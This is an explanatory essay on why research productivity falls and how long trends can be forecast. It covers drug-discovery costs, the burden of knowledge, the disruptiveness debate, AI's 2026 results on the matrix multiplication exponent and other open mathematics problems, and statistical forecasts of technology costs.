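The 2012 paper proposed four causes, including the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle to sell new songs if every Beatles record were free and nobody tired of them. Drugmakers face similar competition from generics, off-patent drugs that often cost a tenth as much as the branded versions. Generics filled about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90 percent. Companies therefore turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where earlier research mostly failed.

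Regulators also became more cautious. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress required drugmakers to prove that new drugs worked. Drug scandals usually lead to new rules, and regulators seldom remove old ones. Some of the extra spending therefore paid for better evidence, which a count of approvals doesn't measure.

The 2012 paper also attributed the decline to a tendency to overspend. While profits were high, companies racing to be first with a drug kept adding staff and projects, some of which probably achieved little. Finally, the industry relied too heavily on basic research and brute force, expecting that testing enough molecules against a single protein would produce drugs that worked in patients.

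Scannell and Bosley built a model that shows why brute force can disappoint. Each candidate drug has a true value in patients and a score on a laboratory test, such as an experiment on mice. The test's predictive validity, ρ, is the correlation between the two, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, the candidate with the highest score among *n* has an expected true value of

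ρ × m(n)

where m(n) is the average top score among *n* candidates. The table gives this value in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Candidates tested | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Starting from 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, a company gains as much by raising the correlation to 0.6 as by testing ten times as many molecules. Scannell and Bosley used a different measure of success, the share of selected candidates that would really work, and also found that a 0.1 change in correlation often outweighed a tenfold change in throughput. They suspect that most drug researchers would consider a 0.1 difference small or be unable to detect it. A slight decline in the quality of laboratory tests could therefore cancel out large gains in testing speed.

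Scannell and Bosley think such a decline happened because good tests became commercially useless. Animal experiments predicted quite well which drugs would cure bacterial infections or lower blood pressure in people. The resulting drugs worked and eventually became cheap generics, so companies moved on to diseases for which they had only poor tests. This remains a hypothesis, partly because companies seldom measure directly how well test results correlate with results in people. But it is more specific than the usual explanation that researchers have picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell and Bosley object that the low-hanging fruit explanation risks being circular if the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is the falling productivity it is meant to explain.

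### The recovery since 2010

The decline in new drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. Michael Ringel and colleagues reported in 2020 that the number had begun to rise, and annual approvals roughly doubled after 2010. Much of the recovery is due to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can find the patients who have it and build laboratory tests that predict fairly well how they will respond to a drug. But many of these diseases are rare, so the average new drug can help fewer people than before. The recovery is also small compared with the hundredfold fall.

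Drug development costs were still rising in 2025. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, an increase of about half after inflation. One very successful class of drugs can hide weak returns across the rest of the industry. Deloitte put the return on large companies' research at 7.0 percent in 2025, but only 2.9 percent without the GLP-1 drugs, which include the weight-loss injection semaglutide.

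### AI-designed drugs in human trials

AI has already shortened the early stages of some projects. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target protein and design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal. The company says it needed about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety studies. Publishing results from a trial in 71 patients took more than four years after that. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 milliliters in patients on a placebo. The results are encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients.

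Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with physics simulations and machine learning, has gone further. Its owner, Takeda, announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in large late-stage trials. Other projects have failed, including an eczema drug from BenevolentAI that did no better than a placebo in 2023.

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the best overall count of how molecules discovered with AI perform in trials. Of the 24 that had completed phase I trials, which mainly test safety, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, close to the usual rate. With so few drugs, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The health data company IQVIA (2026) reported a "credible signal" of success from AI-enabled programs. It also found that most of the AI research deals drug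 companies signed in 2025 were for discovery, the stage before human trials.

Faster discovery alone has a limited effect on how long a drug takes to develop. Suppose a drug takes twelve years: four to find and prepare a molecule and eight for human trials and regulatory review. If AI cuts the first four years to one, the drug takes nine. Even instant discovery would leave eight years, a speedup of 1.5 times. Brooks applied the same arithmetic to programming tools.

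Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter phase I win approval, and failures account for about 75 percent of development costs, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Raising the success rate in phase I saves relatively little, because companies still need as many phase II and III trials per approved drug. But if AI doubled the success rate in phase II, companies would need only half as many phase II trials per approved drug.

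That requires AI to predict better what will work in patients, which means a higher ρ in Scannell and Bosley's model. Scannell expected AI's effect on the industry's productivity to be modest in the near term, because the biological data on poorly treated diseases are too unreliable to train accurate models. The successes of rentosertib and zasocitinib came after that forecast, but two drugs are too few to overturn it.

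### The burden of knowledge

One explanation for falling productivity in other sciences is that each generation of researchers starts from nothing and has more to learn than the last before it can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or specializing more narrowly, but narrow specialists need larger teams to cover the same ground.

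In US patent records from the last quarter of the 20th century, Jones found that the average age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Team size grew by about 17 percent per decade, and a measure of specialization, based on how seldom inventors switched fields, rose by about 6 percent per decade.

Jones estimated that Nobel Prize winners and other famous innovators began active research at about age 23 at the start of the 20th century and about 31 at the end. They did not make up for the later start by becoming more productive late in life. Jones calculated that the delay reduced an innovator's lifetime potential by about 30 percent. That is more than the share of working years lost, because the lost years are unusually creative.

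Teams might also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper travel and email. The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed a more direct test, because it suddenly gave mathematicians elsewhere access to much unfamiliar work. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found that team sizes then grew more in the fields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest. Since email and cheap flights were available in every field, this supports Jones's explanation.

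### Tainter and the cost of complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued more broadly in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and institutions. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Eventually a society spends so much on upkeep that it has few reserves for a new crisis. Tainter saw the same pattern in science, where early researchers made general discoveries with little money, while their successors needed large teams and expensive equipment to make narrower ones.

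Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Tainter tested this idea on US patents in 2010. From 1974 to 2005, patents per inventor fell by more than 20 percent. They fell even in young fields, including solar and wind power.

Patents per inventor are a poor guide to technical progress, however. If larger teams produce more valuable patents, the ratio falls even though nobody has become less productive. The price of solar panels fell steeply over the same three decades. The study supports the claim that inventing takes more people than it used to, but it does not show that technology is improving more slowly or approaching a limit.

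### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied a similar argument to AI in a 2011 essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected AI to surpass humans and transform civilization by about 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough without software as capable as the human mind. To write it, programmers would need either a detailed understanding of the brain or a way to design intelligence from scratch.

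Allen and Greaves expected the first route to be slowed by what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more special cases and new theories they need to explain it. The second route looked no better, because the AI programs of the time worked on narrow tasks and failed outside them. Allen and Greaves thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

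Kurzweil replied that the brain's basic design must be much simpler than the finished organ. After compression, the human genome contains about 50 million bytes of information, perhaps half of it about the brain, which is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one. The genome must encode patterns that repeat many times, and learning supplies the rest. He also pointed out that IBM's question-answering program Watson had acquired much of its knowledge from about 200 million pages of text, rather than from facts programmers entered by hand.

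Allen and Greaves were largely right about brain science. Kurzweil had expected scientists to reverse-engineer the human brain by the end of the 2020s, which now looks very unlikely. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in the human brain.

But AI advanced without waiting for brain science. Neural networks trained on huge amounts of data acquired abilities that nobody had designed in detail, and by late 2026 they had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. The essay's forecast runs to 2100, so it is too early to judge the date, but its main reason for expecting a long delay has turned out to be wrong. Scientists still cannot fully explain how these networks work, but so far this has not stopped developers from improving them.

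### Is science becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in Nature suggesting that science had changed in a way that mattered more than its cost. Across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, they found that new work had become much less likely to make older work obsolete. They used the CD index, which compares how later papers cite a study with how they cite its references. The formula is

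CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the study but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that later researchers ignore the older work entirely, and −1 means that they always cite it along with the study. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A Nobel-winning 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which built on established theorems to calculate the behavior of electrons, scores −0.22. From 1945 to 2010, the average for the physical sciences fell from 0.36 to zero.

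When a study has no references, *B* and *R* are zero, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. The index can therefore make an ordinary paper look as disruptive as possible just because a database is missing its reference list.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that this error produced most of the decline. A bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers with a score of 1 from the original study's charts, although the study's calculations included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. The decline for patents became much smaller. They also checked the original documents for samples of entries with a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did cite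 earlier work. Such errors are more common in older records, so better record-keeping could look like a decline in disruptiveness.

The three original researchers replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025). They noted that Holst and colleagues had drawn their sample of papers from a different database, in which about a fifth of the classifiable entries were not research. These included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and some *Captain Underpants* books. When Park and colleagues applied their critics' statistical correction to the original data, the average score of papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, almost as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

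Nature published a version of the criticism, along with a reply, in August 2026. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, says that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, although in their published title the critics claim only that data errors "can partially drive" it. The corrected fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the original fall in the physical sciences, though the correction also adjusts for other changes in citation habits. Most of the decline in the 2023 charts was probably not real, but a smaller one remains after this particular correction.

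Even the smaller decline may partly reflect longer reference lists, an effect Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) describe in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. Suppose ten later papers cite a study, two of them also cite its references, and ten others cite only the references. The study's disruption score is (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. If later papers cite more work, four of the ten might also cite the references, and twenty others might cite only the references. The score would then fall to (6 − 4)/30, or 0.07, although the study's contribution is the same. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) go further and reject the index itself in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

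Other methods also point to a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found one. Some did not use citations, including an analysis of patent texts and studies of car models and Brazilian forró music. All three researchers behind the 2023 study helped write the paper, and the team found the studies mainly by searching for papers that cited their own and related work. The exceptions include a study that found AI research became more disruptive after 2014, though another found that AI patents became less disruptive.

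A decline in average disruptiveness would not show that science was slowing. One large study found that the share of papers with a positive disruptiveness score fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same each year. By this measure, science resembles the drug industry before 2010, when work increased greatly but the number of breakthroughs held steady. Less disruptive products can also be much better. By a similar index, the most disruptive phones from the four makers studied were their earliest models, but few people would prefer them to later ones.

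### Which limits apply to an AI

The burden of knowledge should affect AI much less than it affects people. A human researcher spends decades learning one specialty and then retires. Developers can train a model once and run thousands of copies, each trained on a wide range of text from medicine, chemistry and statistics. One copy can therefore combine knowledge from fields that would otherwise require a team of specialists.

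A model trained on the entire scientific literature would still lack whatever nobody has written down, and much of that literature is unreliable. When scientists at the drug company Amgen tried to confirm 53 prominent cancer studies, they succeeded with only six. A model trained on such papers learns their errors too, unless it can identify the reliable results or someone repeats the experiments.

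The coordination effort Tainter describes may also shrink, since copies of a model share the same training and can exchange results instantly. But the copies still have to divide up the work and check one another's conclusions, and it isn't known how quickly this effort grows with the number of copies.

The slow steps in medicine would remain. If a trial measures how many patients survive for five years, it takes five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. AI could choose better candidates or find early signs that predict survival, but researchers would first have to confirm in patients that those signs are reliable. New drugs would still compete with cheap generics, and regulators would still want evidence from human trials.

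AI research depends much less on such waiting, because most of its experiments are quick and developers can try a new training method without a regulator's approval. They do have to pay for computing, which limits AI research much as clinical trials limit medicine. Mathematicians need no patients and, for most problems, no expensive experiments, so an AI that has absorbed the literature faces the fewest of these limits in mathematics.

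## How mathematics sped up after decades of slow progress

Most mathematical progress is hard to chart, because a theorem is either proved or it isn't. The exponent of matrix multiplication is an exception. Researchers lowered this number over more than fifty years, but it hardly moved in the last three decades. In the autumn of 2026, AI broke the record by a wide margin and then proved that the exponent can't be lowered further.

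### What the exponent measures

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns gives another table of the same size, and the ordinary method uses *n* multiplications for each of its *n*² entries, or *n*³ in total. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, describes how the work grows for very large matrices under the best possible method. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) defines it as the greatest lower bound of all powers τ for which some method needs at most a constant times *n*^τ arithmetic operations. It cannot be less than 2, because writing down the answer takes *n*² steps.

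For two-by-two matrices the ordinary method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the seven products are

- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

and the rows of the answer are (p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, p₃ + p₅) and (p₂ + p₄, p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆). The top right entry, for example, should be af + bh. Adding p₃ and p₅ gives af − ah + ah + bh, and the unwanted terms cancel.

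Saving one multiplication at the price of many more additions is pointless for eight single numbers. But the formulas also work when the letters stand for blocks of a larger matrix. A matrix with 2^k rows can be halved *k* times, and each halving replaces eight block products with seven, so the total number of multiplications is

7^k = (2^k)^(log₂ 7) = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.81

For matrices with 1,024 rows, that means 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. The extra additions do not raise the exponent, since adding two matrices takes only *n*² steps.

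### The flat stretch near 2.37

Other researchers soon found better identities for larger matrices. The table leaves out a few intermediate records.

| Year | Authors | Exponent at most |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | Ordinary method | 3 |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.808 |
| 1979 | Bini, Capovani, Romani and Lotti | 2.780 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 |
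| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3737 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 |
| 2020 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728596 |
| 2022 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.3719 |
| 2024 | Alman, Duan and four others | 2.3713 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

The best known exponent for matrix multiplication fell by 0.43 in the 21 years after Strassen's discovery and by only 0.004 in the next 34, less than a hundredth of the earlier pace. *Improved bound for complexity of matrix multiplication* (Davie and Stothers, 2013) described its gain, the first in twenty years, as a "small improvement". A forecaster who fitted a curve to the record in 2024 would have predicted that the exponent would level off very close to 2.37.

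Experts had reasons to distrust that curve. Nearly all the records after 1990 came from increasingly elaborate analysis of one identity that Coppersmith and Winograd had found. In 2014 Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved that this exact approach could never get below 2.3725, and that a wide class of variants could not get below 2.3078. Four years later Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams proved a more general result, that a large family of similar identities could not be used to reach 2, which is described in the blog post *Limits on Matrix Multiplication* (2018). These proofs apply only to particular methods, so another method might still do better.

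Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described the 2020 record as the limit of the old method, although modified versions produced a few more small gains. Many researchers believed, with little evidence, that the true exponent was 2. One of them, Chris Umans, told the magazine he wanted it to be 2 because that would be beautiful.

### A faster method, then a proof that it is the last

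OpenAI's model brought the upper bound on the exponent below 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. Together, these two results lowered the bound about 28 times as far as all earlier work since 1990.

Pass reworked the October result into an explicit algorithm that shows where 9/4 comes from. The algorithm depends on multiplying polynomials in bulk. To multiply one polynomial, A, by a list of others, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, it multiplies A by the *c* differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the polynomials' variable. Shifting and adding the results cancels everything except AP₁ at one end and a shifted copy of the last product at the other. The remaining products follow from these one by one. The algorithm uses the gap of empty positions between the two ends to carry part of one more product.

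This way *c* multiplications yield *c* + 2 products, a gain of 2/*c*, but each round also makes the polynomials longer, by about 3/*c*. After many rounds, the method can get as close as one likes to the exponent

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.000 |
| 5 | 2.495 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

With *c* equal to 10, the method already beats every record set before September 2026. As *c* grows, the exponent approaches 9/4. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam proved that no argument of this kind can do better. At that point, 9/4 was still only a limit on a method, as 2.3725 had been.

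OpenAI settled the matter on November 24 with *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, a 111-page paper proving that no method of any kind can beat 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument, which is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. Anyone could then use it to compress certain networks of small calculations, which test whether all the words in a list are different.
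3. Repeating the compression would keep making these networks cheaper.
4. A separate theorem sets a minimum cost for such networks, and enough compression would push them below it, which is impossible.

The paper also shows that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, whatever the value of *n*. Earlier lower bounds were fixed multiples of *n*², such as 2.5*n*², which the new bound exceeds once *n* passes about 620. OpenAI wrote the proof that the exponent is 9/4 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by the website Go Check Yourself, rebuilt that proof from scratch and confirmed it with two separate checking programs.

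The flat stretch near 2.37 was temporary, while 2.25 is a real limit. The chart alone was not enough to tell which was which. Until November, the best evidence on where progress would end showed only that the exponent lay somewhere between 2 and the current record.

None of this makes computers faster. Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication, so a practical method with an exponent of 2.25 would have reduced the computation AI needs. But the exponent ignores constant factors, and Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. If a method took 10¹² × *n*^2.25 steps, it would be faster than the ordinary *n*³ method only for matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows. The limit also does little to constrain engineers, who can keep reducing constant factors and making better use of memory.

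### The wave of solved problems

AI solved hundreds of other open problems in the same months. Around the start of August, OpenAI announced ten results on questions where there had been no progress for at least a decade. It valued the computing at roughly $2,000. In the announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, this seems to be the total for all ten results, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each.

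On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it had given its model about 4,000 major open problems, so the model made progress on about 9 percent of them. The model completely solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. By October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with Anthropic's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

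Totals of solved problems can be misleading. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 entries on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some of them had been solved years earlier, but nobody had updated the list. A useful count has to be limited to problems that many people cared about.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the best attempt so far to measure the speedup, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. By its count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by brute search, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

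Ranking by mentions favors problems with memorable names in fields that publish a lot. ProofAtlas's *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) avoids this by having language models compare the importance of problems in pairs, but that introduces the models' own biases. OpenAI's October release included results on 90 of those 500 problems, so the wave of results appears in both rankings. A more serious weakness is that AI developers targeted famous problems, while most mathematicians spend their careers on questions that would never make either list. The counts therefore probably overstate how much mathematics as a whole sped up.

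Broader measures from before the autumn showed a smaller change. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026) plotted public records of discoveries over time. AI agents did all the data collection and analysis, and METR warned that mistakes probably remained. METR concluded, as quoted in Human Progress' *Public Cyber Vulnerability Discoveries Have Accelerated Sharply*, that discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, mathematical results "somewhat", and optimizations not dramatically. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, June 2026) found no increase in the number of theorems, figures or tables per scientific paper. Both studies came too early to include the largest results.

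### Were the ideas hard to find?

Up to 2024, matrix multiplication looked like a clear example of ideas getting harder to find. Two people set the 1990 record, while the 2024 record took six and lowered the exponent by only about 0.0002. But the difficulty was specific to one line of work. OpenAI's October proof drew on a theory that Strassen had published in 1988, so an important ingredient had been available for almost forty years. People also had little trouble following the proof. Within four weeks, Pass and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, had each written up an explicit version.

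Some other proofs also combined known ideas that nobody had put together. One of the October papers, which took a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". These are anecdotes, but they fit the argument that the burden of knowledge limits a model less than it limits a human specialist.

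The wave of solutions is consistent with the findings of Bloom and colleagues, because AI also increased the effort enormously. A mathematician may attempt a few dozen serious problems in a lifetime. A company that pays a few hundred dollars per attempt can try 4,000, and even if it fails at more than 90 percent of them, it will solve more such problems than the whole profession does in years. Part of the speed-up must come from the number of attempts.

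Returns could diminish again. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in September that people were mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent endless new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but nobody would learn anything from most of them. Tao compares this to a country surrounded by ocean that runs short of drinking water. djbinder's list will run low. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would last about 13 months, so this count must flatten by early 2028 even if AI keeps improving.

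### Why other fields may not follow

Mathematics suits AI partly because checking an answer takes so little effort. OpenAI's paper on the Riemann zeta function, the October step mentioned above, is 199 pages long, but its formal statement in Lean is only nine lines. A reader who understands those nine lines can rely on the computer to check the proof. Developers can also use such checks to reward correct proofs in reinforcement learning. Problems without a Lean proof can sometimes be checked automatically in other ways. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems chosen so that a program can verify any proposed solution.

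Software vulnerabilities are also easy to check, since a researcher can often confirm one by running an attack, and METR found the sharpest acceleration there. But optimizations are usually easy to test too, and they had not accelerated much by August. Easy checking evidently helps but is not enough. Fields that must wait for experiments, or whose results call for expert judgment, don't have this advantage.

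Proofs also have to be useful to someone. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them. People need far longer to understand the 372 solutions than a model took to find them. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt imagines mathematical progress stalling even though AI has become far better at mathematics than any human. He presents this as a future to avoid, not a prediction.

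## What the records of many technologies show about long trends

The histories of airliners, chips, reactors and solar panels suggest different forecasts for AI, so people can pick whichever one supports the view they already hold. This is harder to do with a large sample. Several research groups have collected records for dozens of technologies and tested how well simple rules would have predicted them.

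### How well trends predict costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, gave the most accurate forecasts. A general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was almost as accurate. A formula combining both laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

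The two laws performed similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Suppose cost falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year while cumulative production grows at 30 percent. The exponent in Wright's law is then 10/30, so cost falls by about 21 percent each time cumulative production doubles, and both laws give the same forecast. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), later work from the same research group, the two laws' forecasts were usually off in the same direction and by similar amounts.

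If production stopped growing exponentially, Moore's law would predict the same pace of improvement as before, while Wright's law would predict a slowdown. Nagy and colleagues had few examples of falling production, so their results mostly describe technologies whose industries were still expanding.

### A forecast with an error band

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random surprise, and the surprises add up over time. The forecast for τ years ahead is

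y(t + τ) = y(t) + μτ

where y is the natural logarithm of cost and μ is its average yearly change. If the surprises are independent, the forecast error has a variance of

s² × (τ + τ²/m)

where s is the standard deviation of the surprises and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ. The τ term comes from future surprises. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters most in long forecasts from short records. For a 20-year forecast, the two terms are 20 and 80 with five past changes, but 20 and 12 with 33.

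In practice, surprises tend to persist. Farmer and Lafond matched the observed errors best by assuming that a fraction θ = 0.63 of each year's surprise carries over into the next year's change. The variance then becomes

s² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

For solar panels, the data cover 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when the price was $0.82 per watt, and give estimates of μ = −0.10 and s = 0.15. Over five years the logarithm of the price should fall by 0.5, which multiplies the price by 0.61. The standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.47, so the 95 percent range extends a factor of about 2.5 above and below the forecast. The table also gives the chance of a plateau, meaning that the logarithm falls by less than a quarter of what the trend predicts.

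| Years after 2013 | Median price per watt | 95 percent range | Chance that the price has not fallen | Chance of a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.20–$1.25 | 14% | 21% |
| 20 | $0.11 | $0.01–$1.07 | 4% | 10% |

The range of forecast prices is much wider after 20 years, but the chance of no progress is smaller because the expected fall in price grows faster than the uncertainty. Actual prices fell a little faster than the median forecast, which was 45 cents for 2019, when panels cost less than 40 cents.

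Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five past changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts. They found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, although few of the records were long enough to test this.

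The band can still give false confidence. For transistors, whose price fell by about 39 percent a year with relatively little scatter, the same calculation puts the chance of a five-year plateau below 1 percent. But the formula uses only past scatter, so it doesn't account for obstacles like the rise in drag near the speed of sound, which stopped airliners from getting faster after decades of steady gains.

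### Smooth curves or sudden steps

Sood and Tellis reported in a 2005 article that long flat stretches broken by jumps were more common in technologies' performance than smooth S-curves. Many managers learn to expect an S-curve, in which performance improves faster as money and researchers arrive and more slowly as the technology matures. *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (Sood and Tellis, 2004) tested this idea on performance data for 23 technologies.

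In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues compared forecasting methods on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. They recorded the best product on sale each year and held back the last five years of data to test the forecasts. When the methods used only past performance, the typical exponential forecast was off by a factor of about 1.6 and the typical logistic forecast by about 1.3. Predicting no change did slightly better than the logistic forecast, and a model in which performance alternates between jumps and flat periods did best, at about 1.2.

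That last result makes sense because some technologies went a long time without improving. The average time between improvements was about 20 years for incandescent bulbs and more than three years for liquid-crystal displays, but only 15 months for magnetic storage. For some technologies, five years without improvement was therefore ordinary and weak evidence that they had reached a limit.

The steps in performance are consistent with the steadier trends in cost. The best product on sale improves only when a company releases a better one, while an industry's average cost can fall a little every year as factories become more efficient. A forecaster who tracks only record performance should therefore expect more apparent stalls than one who tracks average cost.

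### Why ceilings are hard to estimate

An S-curve looks almost exponential at first, so its ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Even at 10 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, for example from 40 percent a year to 36, and the usual ups and downs can easily hide a difference that small.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that even perfect data may not reveal where growth will level off. In one of its examples, growth is exactly exponential until halfway to the ceiling and only then begins to slow. Curves with very different ceilings are therefore identical until the one with the lower ceiling starts to slow. Similarly, early sales of a product can be no guide to how many people will eventually want it if early buyers behave differently from later ones.

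S-curves fitted to early data tend to have a midpoint close to the present and a ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance early on.

A forecast of the US population fits this pattern. Early in 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed published a logistic curve fitted to the census counts from 1790 to 1910, as *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* recounts. The curve had a ceiling of 197 million, a little over twice the 1910 population, and a midpoint in 1914, just after the data ended. It stayed within 4 percent of the census through 1950. But the 2020 census counted 331 million people, and Forgotten Theories' *Verhulst's 1838 logistic fits the US census 1790-1910 within 3.5%* finds that a logistic curve fitted to the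 1790–1910 counts falls 140 million short of that.

An exponential forecast would have missed by even more. The population grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1900 to 1910, and at that rate it would have reached about 750 million by 2020. Pearl and Reed were right that growth would slow but wrong about the limit. Pearl made a worse mistake with the world population, which he expected to level off at 2.6 billion, according to Time's *Flattened Population*. It had reached 7.3 billion when Nautilus published *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*

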